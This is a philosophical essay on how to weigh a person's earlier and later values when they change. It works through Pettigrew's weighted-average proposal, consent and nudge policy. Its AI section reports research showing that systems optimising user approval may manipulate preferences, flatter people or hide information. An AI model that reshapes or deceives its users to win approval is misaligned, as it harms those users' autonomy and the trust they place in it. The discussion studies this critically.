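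Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Becoming a parent can be both. She argues that people can't choose whether to have such an experience in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and picking the one they prefer. She suggests they might instead ask whether they want to discover the new life and the person they would become.

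Ada did not want to find out what the gambler's life was like, so by this test she should refuse. But a more curious mother might accept, and curiosity seems a weak reason to give up caring about a child.

Richard Pettigrew discusses Paul's argument at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He considers treating our ignorance of how we would value an experience like any other uncertainty. Suppose Ada thought she was equally likely to love the gambling life and score it 9 or to hate it and score it −5. Its expected score by her later values would be (9 − 5)/2 = 2. Paul objects that people who base such estimates on other people's experience may no longer be choosing authentically for themselves. Even if Ada knew she would score the life 9, she would still have to decide how much that should matter to her now.

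### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew came to the problem after struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends more than the things parents do, but he had seen some friends reverse that order once they had children. He rejects three ways of avoiding the conflict between a person's earlier and later values. The first is to deny that her basic utilities really change, the second is to rely on the utility she assigns to having various utilities, and the third is to hold that one utility function is correct for everyone.

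In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision should treat themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The collective's utility for an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities those selves give it. In his example, Aneri must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. Police work would suit her later values very slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones, so the diagonal view favours the police. On Pettigrew's view, her present dislike of police work also counts, and if it has enough weight, she should choose conservation.

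Let *w* be the weight of Ada's prior values, so that her current values get 1 − *w*. The unchanged life scores 6*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 5*w*, and the gambling life scores −8*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 17*w*. The unchanged life scores higher if 22*w* is more than 8, so *w* must be more than 4/11, or about 0.36.

| Weight of prior values | Unchanged life | Gambling life |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 9 |
| **0.25** | 2.25 | 4.75 |
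| **4/11** | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| **0.5** | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| **1** | 6 | −8 |

The unchanged life scores 14 points higher than the gambling life by her prior values and only 8 points lower by her current values, so it can have the higher weighted score even if her prior values get less than half the weight.

This calculation counts the gambler's values against the unchanged life, although Ada would never have held them in that life. If we average each life's scores only over the values she would hold at some time in that life, the unchanged life scores 6 and the gambling life still scores 9 − 17*w*. The unchanged life then scores higher whenever *w* is more than 3/17, or about 0.18.

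Both thresholds depend on the scale of each row. If we halve the values in the bottom row, the first threshold falls from 4/11 to 2/9. Pettigrew therefore looks for ways to match the scales of different selves. He considers, for example, finding a difference that matters equally to both selves. If an hour of toothache is as bad for Ada now as it was before the implant, we could use it as a common unit. But this assumes the implant did not change how much she minds pain.

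### What could justify a weight

We could weight each set of values by how long Ada holds it, as in the compromise that Voorhoeve rejected. If she spent twenty years as a devoted mother before the implant, the unchanged life comes out ahead on the first calculation unless she gambles for more than 35 years, since 20/(20 + 35) = 4/11. If she got the implant after only ten years, she would reach the same threshold after 17.5 years of gambling. So anyone who wanted the gambling life to come out ahead could operate earlier.

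One could also give more weight to the selves most closely connected to the one who is choosing. Pettigrew discusses a defence of this idea from Parfit's work on identity. Suppose the self who is choosing gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. Before the implant, the unchanged life would score 4.5 and the gambling life −2.9. Afterwards, the unchanged life would score 2.5 and the gambling life 3.9. Ada would therefore refuse the implant beforehand and refuse its removal later, just as she does when she goes by her present utility function.

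Pettigrew also considers whether people owe something to their past selves. If the gambler lives on money she saved when she was a devoted mother, perhaps she should give some weight to what she wanted then. This is an attractive reason not to ignore the past, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be above 4/11. It would also give Ada's prior values less weight if she had never saved anything, though whether she saved has little to do with whether the implant was bad for her.

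Values acquired by corruption might deserve no weight at all. If they get any weight, a strong enough craving could outweigh Ada's prior values, as it could when we weighted desires by how fitting they are. If the device had made her score the gambling life 60, her prior values would need more than 59/73 (about 0.81) of the weight to prevail. With no weight on her current values, the gambling life scores −8 however strong the craving is. Discounting her love of gambling in our measure of her well-being could only lower the score to 0. Pettigrew's method can reach −8 because it is a rule for making decisions, and a decision can take into account values the person no longer holds.

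But if her current values never counted, her carers would have no reason to take her to a gaming hall she loves instead of one she dislikes. We could ignore corrupted values only when deciding whether to create or reverse the corruption, treating the change itself differently from what follows it, as with Beth's lost book. On that view, though, the generous miser's relatives would have to count only his earlier miserliness when deciding whether to reverse the effects of his head injury.

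### Reversing the change against her will

Ada now refuses to have the implant removed. Doctors separate what would be good for a patient from whether she consents to it. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and her doctors can respect the refusal without believing that death would be good for her.

We need some rule about which consent counts, and a natural one is to ignore any approval that the operation itself produced. Under this rule, Ada's gratitude for the implant doesn't excuse whoever put it in. Her refusal of the second operation still counts, odd as it may seem to respect a refusal that comes from corrupted values, because removing the implant did not produce those values. The rule therefore protects the devoted mother from being given the implant and the gambler from having it removed against her will.

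One could object that this leaves the result of a crime in place, since a court may return a stolen painting to its owner even if an innocent buyer has come to love it. But the owner and the buyer are different people, and the buyer loses only the painting. Ada is both the victim of the theft and the person who would lose something if we undid it.

The timing of the operation matters too. If a surgeon could remove the device while Ada was still unconscious from the first operation, few people would want him to wait for her to wake up and refuse. The four numbers in her grid are the same then as ten years later, so they can't explain why the timing matters. Consent can explain it, because doctors often treat unconscious patients according to the wishes they have already expressed, and at that point Ada has expressed only her old ones. After ten years, the surgeon would be overruling a decision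 she has made many times.

Doctors could override Ada's refusal to have the implant removed if it had made her incompetent to decide. As with anorexia patients, they would need evidence of incompetence other than her having the wrong values. If competence is enough to make a refusal binding, and Ada is competent, the surgeon must leave the implant in, even if we are sure she would be better off without it. Pettigrew observed in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers had hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

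### What public policy should promote

Governments change people's choices in milder ways, such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended these "nudges" as a way to make people better off as judged by themselves. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Sunstein later saw a problem with this test. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values changed.

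Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows how a test of later approval can go wrong. She wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waited three months, there would be no such risk. But if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited. A clinic that nudged her to conceive at once could therefore expect her to approve later, although she now has strong reason to wait. Pettigrew instead proposes using weighted averages, so that her later approval counts but doesn't decide the matter alone.

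Haybron and Tiberius proposed a broader standard, pragmatic subjectivism, in *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015). They argue that when governments try to promote well-being, they should promote what people themselves see as good for them. This standard applies to policy and leaves open what well-being is, so an official who believes that friendship benefits everyone could accept it out of respect for citizens who see their lives differently. Haybron and Tiberius focus on people's values concerning their own lives, which are usually more stable than their passing preferences.

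If Ada's town asked residents whether to pay for a concert hall or more slot machines, then under pragmatic subjectivism, officials should count her present view of her own good. That seems reasonable even to someone who thinks she is mistaken, because officials who could dismiss her values as corrupted could dismiss other unpopular values too.

Pragmatic subjectivism needs a further rule for policies that change people's values. Otherwise, a government could put value-changing implants in everyone and then point out that it was giving people what they saw as good for them. Defenders can reply that officials must go by the views people hold before a policy begins. This rule would forbid the government to put in the implants, but if a criminal had already put them in ten thousand people, it would also forbid officials to remove them by force. So pragmatic subjectivism supports strong protection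 against corruption but only a voluntary programme for reversing it. Both policies respect people's authority over their own lives, but if well-being doesn't depend on people's own views of it, leaving the implants in could make those people much worse off.

### AI systems that influence their users

An AI system that serves the same person for years can change what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of the person's preferences such a system should try to satisfy. In their model, each of the system's actions can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores the system's actions.

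In one example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, turning him into a conspiracy theorist yields a positive total by the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). Carroll and colleagues point out that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

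They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Five correspond closely to standards we have applied to Ada:

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Those the user has at that step | Can reward the system for making the user easier to please |
| **Final reward** | Those the user has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
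| **Initial reward** | Those the user had at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later user miserable |
| **Natural shifts** | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on those preferences |
| **ParetoUD** | All those the user could come to have | May allow the system to do nothing |

Real-time reward resembles the diagonal view. A system using it would give Ada the implant, since 9 is more than 6, and so would a system using final reward. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers, resembles final reward. A model trained this way may learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information.

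A system that served initial reward would protect Ada from the implant if the system started work before the operation. If it started afterwards, it would treat the gambler's values as the initial ones and try to keep her gambling. Serving initial values can have bad results even when those values are uncorrupted. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would keep pushing him to write, even though he would by then score each step −10.

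ParetoUD lets a system act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other policy can improve on by one set of preferences without being worse by another. Before the implant, the device fails the test because it scores −8 by Ada's prior values, while doing nothing scores 6. Afterwards, removal fails because it scores 1 by her current values, while leaving the device in scores 9. The system would do nothing in both cases, as the consent rule also required of the surgeon.

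The other three objectives have similar faults. A system could maximise real-time reward only in ways that don't change how the user's preferences would have developed, but it might then be able to do very little. It could maximise only the next reward, but it might still offer clickbait, which pleases people at first and later destroys their trust. Or its designers could choose one set of preferences as correct, but they would then have to defend that choice.

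In these toy examples, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how users' preferences will change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with full knowledge. They also show that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, much as Ada and Cora have the same grid but different histories. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh changing preferences.

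Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should control how their systems influence the development of people's preferences over time, instead of picking one set of preferences to satisfy. They want people's values to remain coherent, reflectively endorsed and based on accurate beliefs. They also want limits on manipulation, and systems that leave people able to act when the future is uncertain. Ada's love of gambling is coherent, she endorses it, and it need not rest on a false belief. So if these requirements rule out an implant like hers, they do so mainly through the limits on manipulation. Those limits have to distinguish manipulation from education without relying only on what the person thinks afterwards.

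Too much protection also causes problems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied closely to people's past preferences will fit them less and less well as they and their society change. For example, an assistant that had known Ada at fifteen should not have kept defending her teenage ambitions for the next twenty years.

### Whether there are true values to miss

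Much of this discussion treats corruption as a conflict between preferences, including preferences about how one's own values should develop. Wei Dai, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, objected to this description in an online exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He compared it to saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their mathematical beliefs will develop. Many mathematicians would answer that they want their beliefs to be true, and that their preferences about the process are only guesses about how to reach true ones.

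If there are truths about what people should value, a person whose values change for the worse loses more than the satisfaction of an earlier preference, because she may spend the rest of her life pursuing the wrong things. Dai noted that if there are no such truths, the values people end up with are at least still theirs, so not everything is lost. He thought that because nobody can yet be sure which view is right, talking only about preferences may make the problem seem less serious than it is.

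If there are true values, the weight we give a person's values would reflect how good they are as evidence of what is worthwhile. In a project summary published by the University of Bristol, Pettigrew compares averaging the utilities of different selves to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea level. Averaging the scientists' judgments helps because they are all estimating the same fact, and their errors may partly cancel. If Ada's values are also estimates of a fact, we have a new reason to give her love of gambling no weight. The implant would have made her love gambling whether or not it was worthwhile, so her love of it is not evidence that it is.

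The same reasoning applies to the miser's generosity, which a head injury produced without regard to the value of friendship. His new values may still be correct, as a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees is correct on a 30-degree day. To find out whether they are, we would need evidence about friendship that is independent of his injury. We would also need to check Ada's earlier values, since her upbringing may have given her the wrong ones. Restoring them just because they came first could give her back mistaken values.
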